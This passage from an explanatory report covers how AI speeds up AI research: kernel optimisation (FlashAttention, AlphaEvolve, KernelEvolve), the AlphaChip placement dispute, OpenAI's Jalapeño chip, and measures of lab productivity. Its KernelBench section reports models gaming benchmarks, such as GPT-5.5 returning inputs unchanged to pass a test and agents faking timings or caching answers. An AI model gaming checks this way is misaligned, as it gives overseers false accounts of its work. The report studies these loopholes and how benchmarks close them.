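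Programmers also merge operations. If three simple steps run in one kernel instead of three, the chip reads and writes the whole matrix once instead of three times. Finally, they overlap data movement with arithmetic. If a tile takes 3 microseconds to load and 4 to process, loading the next tile during the arithmetic cuts the time per tile from 7 microseconds to 4.

### FlashAttention, a human design

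Tri Dao and colleagues combined tiling and merging in *FlashAttention* (2022). Ordinary attention kernels write the full table of scores to main memory, read it back for the softmax, then write the resulting weights and read those back too. For 10,000 tokens, the table has 100 million entries per head, while the queries, keys and values have fewer than 2 million in total if each vector has 64 entries.

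FlashAttention never writes the table to main memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the procedure, which in simplified form is:

1. Load a block of keys and values into fast memory.
2. Load a block of queries and calculate their scores for those keys.
3. Raise e to the power of each score. Add the results to a running total, and add the values, weighted by the same results, to a running sum.
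4. Discard the scores and go on to the next block. After the last one, divide the sum by the total.

In the earlier example, "Mary hurt herself", the scores were 2, 1 and 0. If the first block holds "Mary" and "hurt", the total is 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11 and the weighted sum of the values is (73.9, 27.2). The second block adds 1 to the total and (10, 10) to the sum. Dividing (83.9, 37.2) by 11.11 gives (7.6, 3.3), the same answer as before. The real kernel also tracks the largest score so far, which keeps the powers of e from growing too large for the chip's number format.

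According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention's traffic to main memory grows with n²d²/M, where n is the number of tokens, d the number of entries in a key and M the size of the fast memory. For ordinary attention, the traffic grows with n². If d is 64 and the fast memory holds 50,000 numbers, FlashAttention moves very roughly a twelfth as much data as ordinary attention. It does no less arithmetic, and in training it does more because it recalculates scores instead of storing them, but it still finishes sooner.

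The FlashAttention kernel appeared five years after the transformer. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo et al., 2025) notes that engineers needed two more years to adapt it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. New chips change which designs are fastest, so programmers have to keep redoing this work. At Meta, one kernel for one type of chip takes an expert two to eight weeks, according to *KernelEvolve* (2025).

### How AlphaEvolve works

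Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a Google DeepMind system that automates much of this trial and error. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks an earlier program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
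2. A language model proposes an edit, listing the lines to replace and the new lines. In 2025 the faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied a large number of ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones.
3. The scoring function runs the new program, starting with easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder ones.
4. The program and its score go into a database, which favours high scores but also keeps varied programs so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

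The search that produced the Evolved Transformer worked in much the same way, but it made random changes instead of using a language model's edits. Selection also matters, since AlphaEvolve did worse in tests on two mathematical problems when the language model always received the original program instead of the improved ones.

### What Google gained

Google applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training its Gemini models. The system could change only the rule that picks tile sizes, so a bad proposal could make the kernel slow but not wrong. It timed proposals on real TPUs using half of a set of matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users, and Google kept the other half for testing. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

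These two figures imply that the kernel took up about 5% of the training time. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's time fell by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. For total time to fall by 1%, the kernel's share must have been 0.01 ÷ 0.187, or 5.3%. This assumes that the average speed-up holds for the mix of shapes in Gemini's training, and that none of the kernel's time overlapped with other work. By Amdahl's law, even a kernel that took no time to run would have cut training time by only about 5%.

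The search also saved engineers' time. It took days, compared with several months by hand according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

AlphaEvolve also edited the low-level code that a compiler had generated for FlashAttention on GPUs. The edits made that kernel up to 32.5% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and outputs 15% faster. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The result covers one configuration of a model Google was already running for users, so it is not evidence of faster training.

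The third gain came from scheduling. Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of memory but still has idle processors, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for choosing a machine for each job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processors that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores −(0.5 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 4), or about −4.9. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score and keeps its processors and memory in balance.

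The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google tested it in a simulator, then confirmed the gain with measurements from its data centres. The rule covers all kinds of jobs and balances ordinary processors against memory, so much of the recovered capacity may be of little use for training AI.

By May 2026 the system had become a core part of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a cache, which had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary data writing in Google's Spanner database by 20% and contributed to TPU circuits. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. That gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already tuned their code heavily.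 The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. AlphaEvolve is now generally available on Google Cloud, according to Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius.

Google has not published full records of these searches, but *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) records 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematical and programming-contest problems. The most common edit was tuning a number, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. Such searches are therefore wasteful, and practical mainly where each test takes little time and computing power.

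### KernelBench and its loopholes

Ouyang and colleagues built KernelBench to compare language models on this work. Each of its 250 tasks supplies a program written in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, and asks for a faster version. The main score is

fast_p = share of tasks with a correct program more than p times as fast as PyTorch's

In early 2025, programs written by the best models ran faster than PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average when the models had one attempt and no feedback. The models did much better when they could use error messages and timings to try again. By 2026, Meta's KernelEvolve system had produced correct and faster programs for all 250 tasks.

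Part of this rise came from weaknesses in the test. *Kevin* (2025) describes a bug that let a program reuse memory where PyTorch had just stored the right answer, so a program that calculated only part of the answer could pass.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found two more problems. The first was a weak baseline, because PyTorch was running without TF32, the tensor cores' shortened number format. Turning on TF32, which takes one line of code, made PyTorch more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks.

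The second was that all the test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1. One task was to set negative numbers to zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test input and, if so, returned it unchanged. The test contained no negative numbers, so the program passed with a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues added tests with inputs that were three times as large, a hundredth as large, or negative.

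With the corrected baseline and harder tests, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. None of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average. For sequences of operations, nearly all of the fall came from the corrected baseline, which lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88. The harder tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85.

An average below 1 does not make the programs useless, because an engineer can keep the fast ones and discard the rest. The share of tasks on which a model beat PyTorch is more informative:

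| Tasks | Best models, one attempt, 2025 | Best models, with feedback, 2025 | GPT-5.5, best of five, stricter test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 12% | 43% | 52% |
| Sequences of operations | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| Whole networks | 12% | 18% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 had five attempts but no feedback, and the two studies used different GPUs, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Models still seem to have improved considerably, since GPT-5.5 was measured against a faster baseline.

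Agents that search for longer also have more chances to find loopholes. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 agent submissions, 14.5% of the total. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other programs replaced the timing function, or stored the right answers during the correctness check and returned them during the timed run.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) closes many of these loopholes by running each kernel inside the software that companies use to serve language models. It measures how quickly the whole system produces tokens and checks whether the model's accuracy has changed. The timing program runs separately, so the kernel's code can't alter it.

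### Results from real workloads

Meta uses KernelEvolve to produce kernels for the models that choose advertisements. Language models write candidate kernels, and a search program selects which to develop further. The system also takes measurements to find out why a kernel is slow, for instance because it is waiting for memory, and gives this information to the language model. Public training data doesn't cover Meta's own MTIA chips, so the system looks up the relevant manuals.

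Individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as PyTorch's versions. The gains for whole models were smaller but still large. According to Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), one advertising model handled over 60% more requests on NVIDIA GPUs than a version that already used optimised kernels. Another trained more than 25% faster on MTIA chips. Meta had more to gain than Google did with Gemini, because its models use many unusual operations for which chip makers supply no kernels. If even one of these operations lacks a kernel, Meta may have to run part of the model on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to each request.

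KernelEvolve also saves successful techniques for later searches, and Meta trains smaller kernel-writing models on records of past searches. The system therefore meets the strict test of self-improvement in a narrow sense, because its results change how it produces the next kernel. Meta has not reported how much this reuse speeds up later searches.

Another system, from NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University, has produced kernels for a public library. In *CAKE*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol write in a special programming language whose compiler pinpoints errors before a program runs. In three searches from scratch for a data-clustering kernel, the median result was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned baseline, compared with 0.93 times as fast when the agents wrote in NVIDIA's usual languages.

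The team then submitted four kernel changes to open-source projects. One change cut the time taken by a matrix-multiplication kernel in FlashInfer, a library for running language models, by 18% to 23% across 35 matrix shapes. In a test with a whole language model, it raised output by up to 7.6% on one GPU but gave no measurable gain when the model was split across four. Ye and colleagues describe the changes as available to the projects, which does not mean the maintainers have accepted them.

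### How much people still contribute

A contest in 2026 gave a rough measure of this. For five FlashInfer kernels, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, compared agents that had expert guidance with a fully automatic system. The figures show speed relative to the contest's baseline:

| Kernel | With human guidance | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
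| Sparse attention | 29.7 | 14.5 |
| Choosing tokens for sparse attention | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet, reading a prompt | 13.7 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated DeltaNet, writing tokens | 1.12 | 0.83 |

People supplied reference code, decided what to measure and changed the approach when the agents got stuck. The automatic system also used different software, so guidance may not explain the whole gap. The very large speedups are probably partly due to weak baselines. In the last row, where the baseline was already good, even the guided agents gained only 12%.

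Better search methods may reduce the need for guidance. A small bug can make a good design look bad at first, so in *K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) a language model made several attempts at each idea before moving on. It kept a ranked list of ideas, separate from the code. The resulting kernels were on average 2.1 times as fast as those from OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. On one public task, K-Search also beat the best human design.

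### Why these gains arrive quickly

A company can install a new kernel on chips it already owns as soon as the kernel passes its tests. Che and Peng (2026) note in *KernelBrain* that a computer can reject a faulty kernel in milliseconds but needs many timed runs to confirm that a good one is faster. Their system saves time by giving only the best candidates a full trial, much as successive halving does. The agents in Ye and colleagues' clustering experiment typically needed about two hours of active searching.

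The savings can pay for more research. A 1% saving on a $100 million training run would free $1 million for other experiments. Google also used Gemini to generate the changes that sped up Gemini's own training.

But no program can exceed its chip's peak speed, so a training run that already reaches 35% of the peak could become at most 2.9 times as fast. The practical limit is lower, since faster kernels don't prevent failed jobs or speed up the links between chips. New chips and architectures will give agents new kernels to optimise, but gains beyond the limits of today's chips have to come from better models or hardware.

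## Can AI design the chips it runs on?

AI can also help design new hardware. A new chip takes much longer to become useful than a faster kernel, because it has to be manufactured first. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess which models people will be running two to five years later.

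### The stages of making a chip

For a large modern chip, the stages take very roughly this long:

| Stage | What happens | Rough time | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers decide what the chip must do and simulate possible designs | 3 to 12 months | Comparing designs |
| Logic | They write code that describes the circuits | 6 to 12 months | Writing and improving the code |
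| Verification | They check that the logic does what the specification requires | 6 to 18 months | Writing tests and tracing bugs |
| Physical layout | They place the components and route the wires | 3 to 9 months | Placement, wiring and timing |
| Tape-out | They run final checks and send the design to the factory | Days to weeks | Little |
| Manufacture | The factory makes and packages the chips | 4 to 6 months | Little |
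| Testing and build-up | Engineers test the chips, write software for them and increase production | 6 months or more | Mainly the software |

These are rules of thumb. Companies seldom publish full timetables, and verification overlaps with the stages on either side of it.

Nearly all the work before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, happens on computers, which is why AI can speed it up. An error that reaches the factory can delay a chip by months, because the company has to correct the design and make the chip again. Engineers therefore have good reason to be cautious about designs from AI. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) recall in *That Chip Has Sailed* that their layout software took a long time to gain the trust of Google's chip team, even after it was beating human experts on the usual measures.

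### How AlphaChip arranges a block

That software, which Google later named AlphaChip, does one part of the physical layout. A chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits. Engineers traditionally arranged the macros by hand, waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the result, and repeated the process for weeks or months.

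Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated the problem as a game and trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning. This agent is a neural network built for the task, not a language model. Each round has four steps:

1. The software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the block into a grid, which had about 30 rows and 30 columns in the 2020 experiments.
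2. The agent places the macros one at a time, starting with the largest. It can't choose squares that are already too full.
3. A simpler program places the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and it pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
4. The software scores the finished layout and uses the score to train the agent, much as Zoph and Le trained their controller.

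The score is

reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

The software estimates a wire's length by drawing the smallest rectangle around everything the wire connects and adding the rectangle's width and height. For components in grid squares (2, 3), (4, 9) and (7, 5), the rectangle is 6 squares wide and 7 high, so the estimate is 13. Congestion measures the demand for wiring space in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how full the squares are.

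These estimates are crude but fast. The agent needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts. If the commercial software took 72 hours to evaluate each one, running even 100,000 evaluations one after another would take more than 800 years.

The agent can apply what it learns on one block to others. Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block. On Ariane, an open-source processor, an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to get close to the result the pre-trained agent reached in six.

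### The 2021 claim and Google's use of the method

The paper in *Nature* claimed that the method takes under six hours to produce layouts that are "superior or comparable" to human ones on all key measures. The six hours don't include pre-training or the later work of placing individual standard cells and routing the real wires, which commercial software still does.

The evidence was a comparison of AlphaChip's layouts with human ones on five TPU blocks. AlphaChip's layouts used less power on three blocks and slightly more on two. The slowest signal missed its deadline by less on all five, but the misses across all signals added up to more on three. In the best case, AlphaChip cut the block's area by 16% and its power by 12%. "Comparable, and sometimes better" fairly describes these results, though five blocks is a small sample.

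Google has used the method in real products. According to Goldie and colleagues, Google sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to the factory in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in 2021 and 25 in Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022. Another seven went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip reduced wire length by more with each generation, compared with the TPU team's own layouts, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

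These deployments are good evidence that the layouts work, because a company is unlikely to risk an expensive chip to promote a research paper. They don't show how many weeks AlphaChip saved on a whole chip, or how much faster it made the finished TPUs. Google announced Trillium in May 2024, about 19 months after its tape-out, so even saving several weeks on layout would have been a small part of the total development time.

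### The dispute over AlphaChip

The dispute began inside Google. In 2022 a second group, which included Igor Markov, wrote a paper claiming that simulated annealing, an older method, did better than AlphaChip. Google declined to publish it after a committee concluded that the experiments did not support the claims. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, then tested Google's public code and also found AlphaChip unimpressive. Markov published a highly critical review in 2024. *Nature* investigated and let the AlphaChip paper stand, with an addendum that described the method in more detail.

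Both sides have something at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini led the work on AlphaChip, and Dean was the senior author. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the San Diego tests, had helped create RePlAce, the software that the AlphaChip team claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues also point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues ran the most thorough outside test, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), and greatly extended it for journal publication in December 2025. They tested three open-source designs, with 133 to 324 macros, in three manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases.

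Simulated annealing, the main rival in these tests, makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, which helps it to escape from layouts that no single change can improve. The usual chance of accepting such a change is

P = e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. If Δ is 0.005, the chance is 37% when T is 0.005 and below 1% once T has fallen to 0.001. Cheng and colleagues ran 80 searches at once, and nine times during each run they replaced all 80 layouts with copies of the best eight.

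Simulated annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own cost formula in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip won the other three, all on the largest design. Final chip quality was another matter. On the two larger designs, human experts beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases. The results for one design, a processor called BlackParrot in an older 45-nanometre technology, show how far the two kinds of measure can diverge:

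| Method | AlphaChip's cost formula | Final wire length | Total missed deadlines | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 |
| Commercial software from Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | – |

Lower is better in every column. The human layout had the worst score on the formula but the best timing, and the human experts needed less than 12 hours for each design. Simulated annealing produced shorter final wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, but AlphaChip had the smaller total of missed deadlines in six.

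The cost formula may be a bigger problem than the learning method. Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one design and checked whether the ones with better scores turned out better in the end. Their rank correlations imply that if you pick two of these layouts, the one with the better score also has the shorter final wiring about 70% of the time. For total missed deadlines the figure is about 55%, barely better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this test that machine learning often works with imperfect training signals, and that it was odd to look only at layouts with good scores. The new test has the same restriction, which makes the formula look less useful than it would across good and bad layouts together, but engineers need the formula to choose among good layouts.

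At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, running AlphaChip on the BlackParrot design would cost about $2,100, compared with about $36 for simulated annealing. A company developing a large chip would gladly pay the difference for a better layout.

### What the new test settles

Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to the earlier San Diego test, and the newer one responds to each:

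| Objection | What the new test did | Is it settled? |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024 | Largely |
| Too little compute | Kept 8 GPUs but raised the number of programs generating practice layouts from 26 to 256; the *Nature* paper used 16 GPUs and 512 programs | Partly |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the length of training and repeated runs that failed | Largely |
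| Outdated chip technology | Added 7-nanometre versions of the designs, and Google's own public 7-nanometre version of Ariane | Partly |

Both sides of the dispute over compute cite the same 2022 Google study. It found that more GPUs gave better layouts, but it tested no more than eight. Cheng and colleagues conclude that eight are enough, while Goldie and colleagues conclude that using fewer than the original 16 is likely to hurt results. The study can't show which is right. It does suggest that having more programs generate practice layouts speeds up training without improving the result.

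On Google's public Ariane design, Cheng and colleagues got better scores from AlphaChip than the reference results Google had published, which suggests that they ran it properly. Simulated annealing still scored slightly better, at 0.750 against AlphaChip's 0.761 (lower is better). It also scored better on a version with 532 macros, made by joining four copies of the design, and took 10 hours instead of 189. AlphaChip could not learn to place that version from scratch but succeeded with pre-training, so Goldie and colleagues were right that pre-training matters. However, Google's files lack the timing data needed to take the Ariane design through to final wiring.

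Outsiders cannot test AlphaChip on new TPU blocks, the case that matters most to Google, because those blocks are secret. The released model was trained on TPU blocks and may do better on new ones than on processors from outside Google. Google also supplies two functions, including the one that scores layouts, only as compiled programs that outsiders can run but not read. In a blind study from 2020, Google's engineers ranked AlphaChip's layouts above those of one leading commercial tool on 13 of 20 TPU blocks and above those of another on 15. The tools' licences forbid Google from publishing detailed comparisons. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of the 2021 claims.

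Cheng and colleagues also left DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google now recommends for placing the standard cells, out of the new test because they wanted to judge the method as first published. The results are strong evidence that AlphaChip does not generally beat good alternatives, but weaker evidence of how well Google's current version works on the company's own chips.

### Smaller jobs: circuits, cells and engineers' questions

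AI may be more useful on small circuits, which, like kernels, a computer can check quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edited the code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit to remove some unnecessary bits, and the TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct results. According to the 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve, standard design software independently found the same saving at a later stage, so this first contribution probably changed the finished chip very little.

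By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues were describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in TPU design. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. Google did not say how much area or power the circuit saved.

PrefixRL, an internal tool that NVIDIA described in 2022, uses reinforcement learning to design circuits such as adders. It adds or removes a connection point, has ordinary design software build the circuit, and receives a reward if the circuit gets smaller or faster. Its best 64-bit adder was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from a leading commercial tool. An adder is a tiny part of a GPU, so this saving shrinks the whole chip by much less than 25%. NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

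Another NVIDIA tool, NVCell, mainly saves time. Every new manufacturing technology requires a new library of standard cells. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said in 2022 that building one used to take about ten people most of a year, and that NVCell could do most of the work in a few days on a couple of GPUs. NVIDIA also trained a language model called ChipNeMo on its own documents and code. It answers engineers' questions, writes scripts for design software and summarises bug reports.

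Redwood, a newer case from Architect Labs, runs on reprogrammable hardware. Engineers can rewire such hardware after it is manufactured, which lets them test logic without waiting for a factory. A design that works there still has to go through physical layout, and the finished chip's speed and power use could be very different.

### Jalapeño: nine months, or sixteen?

In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. They said they had taken it from initial design to tape-out in nine months with help from OpenAI's own models, and believed this was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, co-wrote the 2021 AlphaChip paper.

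Other accounts date the start of the project earlier. Shan, Xie and Nanos write in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that design work began in mid-2024 and that about 16 months passed between hiring the first team members and tape-out in November 2025. Peddie gives the same dates in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by OpenAI's engineers, dates the concept to late 2024 and counts the nine months from the first logic code. The accounts are consistent if the nine months exclude hiring and most of the specification stage.

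Sixteen months is still very fast for a new team, but it is hard to tell how much of the speed came from AI. Google's first TPU took only 15 months, well before language models could help, though it was a much simpler chip. Shan and colleagues take Jalapeño's timetable as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit a strong team, a lot of money and pragmatic design decisions. Broadcom brought long experience in turning designs into finished chips. Nobody has estimated how long the same team would have taken without AI.

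In Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Ho says engineers started hundreds of AI agents to work on verification, signal timing and chip area. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says AI reduced the area of the matrix units by 10% and of another group of arithmetic units by 8%. OpenAI did not fully specify the conditions under which it measured these savings.

In OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the finished chip, Jalapeño, did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, at each system's peak output on three open models. Shan and colleagues watched the tests but did not run the full set themselves. They consider NVIDIA's newer Rubin the right chip to compare it with, since both use the latest type of high-bandwidth memory. In their comparison, Jalapeño produced more text per unit of power than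 Rubin and about the same amount per dollar.

AI's savings in chip area can explain only a little of this lead. If a matrix unit shrinks by 10%, about 11% more units fit in the same space, far short of 1.5 times the work per watt. Most of the gain must have come from other sources, such as the newer memory and a design that moves data less. AI may have contributed to those choices too, but OpenAI has published no figures for that.

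AI also helped after the chips came back from the factory. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped write kernels for Jalapeño and get three open models running fast on it within two months. For selected parts of one model, the AI-written kernels were 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' kernels. This help may be one of the larger time savings, because slow software often holds back new chips.

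### Shorter design time and better chips

A faster design process and a better chip are separate gains. NVCell mostly saves engineers' time, while PrefixRL improves the chip. Saving time can also lead to a better chip, because a team that finishes a task early can use the extra time to improve the design. OpenAI's engineers said they were still making major changes to Jalapeño on the day they froze its logic.

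The stages that AI can't shorten much limit the gain from faster design alone. OpenAI plans to deploy the first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026, about 30 months after the programme began. If AI had cut the nine months of logic and layout to nothing, the other 21 months would remain, so by Amdahl's law the programme would have been only 1.4 times as fast. Shan and colleagues expect most of the production to come at the end of 2027. Measured to that point, the speed-up would be less than 1.3.

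The gains from shorter cycles can still add up over several generations. If each new chip doubles performance per dollar, that performance grows 41% a year with a new generation every 24 months and 59% a year with one every 18 months. The faster rate requires each generation to improve as much as before, but much of the improvement comes from factories and memory makers, which have their own schedules.

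Jalapeño's effect on AI research will also be indirect. It runs finished models and is not designed to train new ones, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on NVIDIA and others, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* points out. It could help research by freeing GPUs for training, or by running the agents that write code and carry out experiments. How much it helps will depend on how many chips OpenAI can get and how it uses the capacity.

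Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design chips from start to finish, so that better chips train better AI, which then designs the next chips. They also want companies without chip engineers to be able to order chips made for their own models. To achieve this, Ricursive's software will have to handle specification and verification as well as layout, the problem AlphaChip addressed.

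## Are AI laboratories measurably faster because they use AI?

AI has sped up particular jobs, such as writing kernels and arranging chip layouts, but a laboratory has dozens of others. It is much harder to measure whether the whole laboratory now produces better models sooner, and most figures that companies publish don't measure this.

### Four measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. Companies also report output per engineer, usually as code per person per day. Some report the share of research tasks that AI leads, but someone has to judge whether AI or a person led each task. The most important measure is how fast models improve, for example the yearly rise in a score that combines many benchmarks.

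In a hypothetical laboratory, ten engineers write 10,000 lines of code a month, enough to prepare 20 experiments. The laboratory's chips can run 20 experiments a month, and about two of them lead to a better model. The engineers then start using agents, which write another 90,000 lines a month. Most of the new code goes into tests, charts and experiments that wait in a queue, because the chips can still run only 20 experiments a month. The experiments that run are prepared more carefully, so slightly more of them lead to a better model.

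| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 0% | 90% |
| Lines per engineer per month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Experiments led by AI | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Successful experiments per month | 2 | 2.2 |

A laboratory could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code and that its engineers produce ten times as much code as before, even if its models improve only 10% faster.

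### Google: far more AI code, a steady pace

The share of Google's new code generated by AI also rose, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while people stayed involved.

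According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. Decrypt also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. AI could still be writing most of the code, since an agent can write nearly every line of a change and need someone to explain the goal or correct a mistake.

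A month later, by contrast, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much looser than the strict definitions.

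Both statements could be true. If progress would have slowed without AI's help, AI could be contributing a lot even though the trend is steady. But the October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, while the November statement is an executive's judgement about the company's own products.

### Anthropic: large numbers, measured in different ways

Anthropic publishes more figures, and they have risen quickly. In June 2026 it said Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an October securities filing, reported by Infobae, the company said that Claude accounted for over 90% of code contributions in September, and that the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

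Anthropic had reported a much lower figure for the second quarter: eight times as much merged code per contributor as in 2021 to 2024. A jump from 8 to 45 in three months would be extraordinary, so the two figures may well be based on different ways of counting code or people.

Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led it. Models can rate far more tasks than people could, but only from what the records contain. The records may show little of a week that a researcher spent deciding that a question was worth asking. Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress.

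Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. One at Anthropic suggested that Claude Mythos Preview made employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Anthropic wrote in April that AI's effect on its overall pace was "well short of" a doubling. METR (2026) also doubted a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

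### How much research is in eight times as much code?

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold figure implies for research. The simplest version of the model is

research output = √(code × everything else)

Taking the square root assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and their other work stays the same, each researcher's output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

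The estimated gain in output depends little on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. The time this frees for other work still raises their output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would code almost all day. Coding 4.2 times as fast would then be enough to explain the extra code, and their output would rise about threefold.

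A laboratory speeds up less than its researchers do, because it also needs compute. Under one proposed rule, the laboratory's speed-up is the researchers' speed-up raised to the power of 0.55, so if researchers work 2.8 times as fast, the laboratory becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's new code takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same work and half of it is barely useful, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and each researcher's output rises only 1.6-fold. Kwa thinks the true figure is probably above two, but others at METR disagree. For the later 45-fold figure, the same formula gives a nearly sevenfold rise in output per researcher, which is hard to believe and suggests that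 much of the newest code adds little.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

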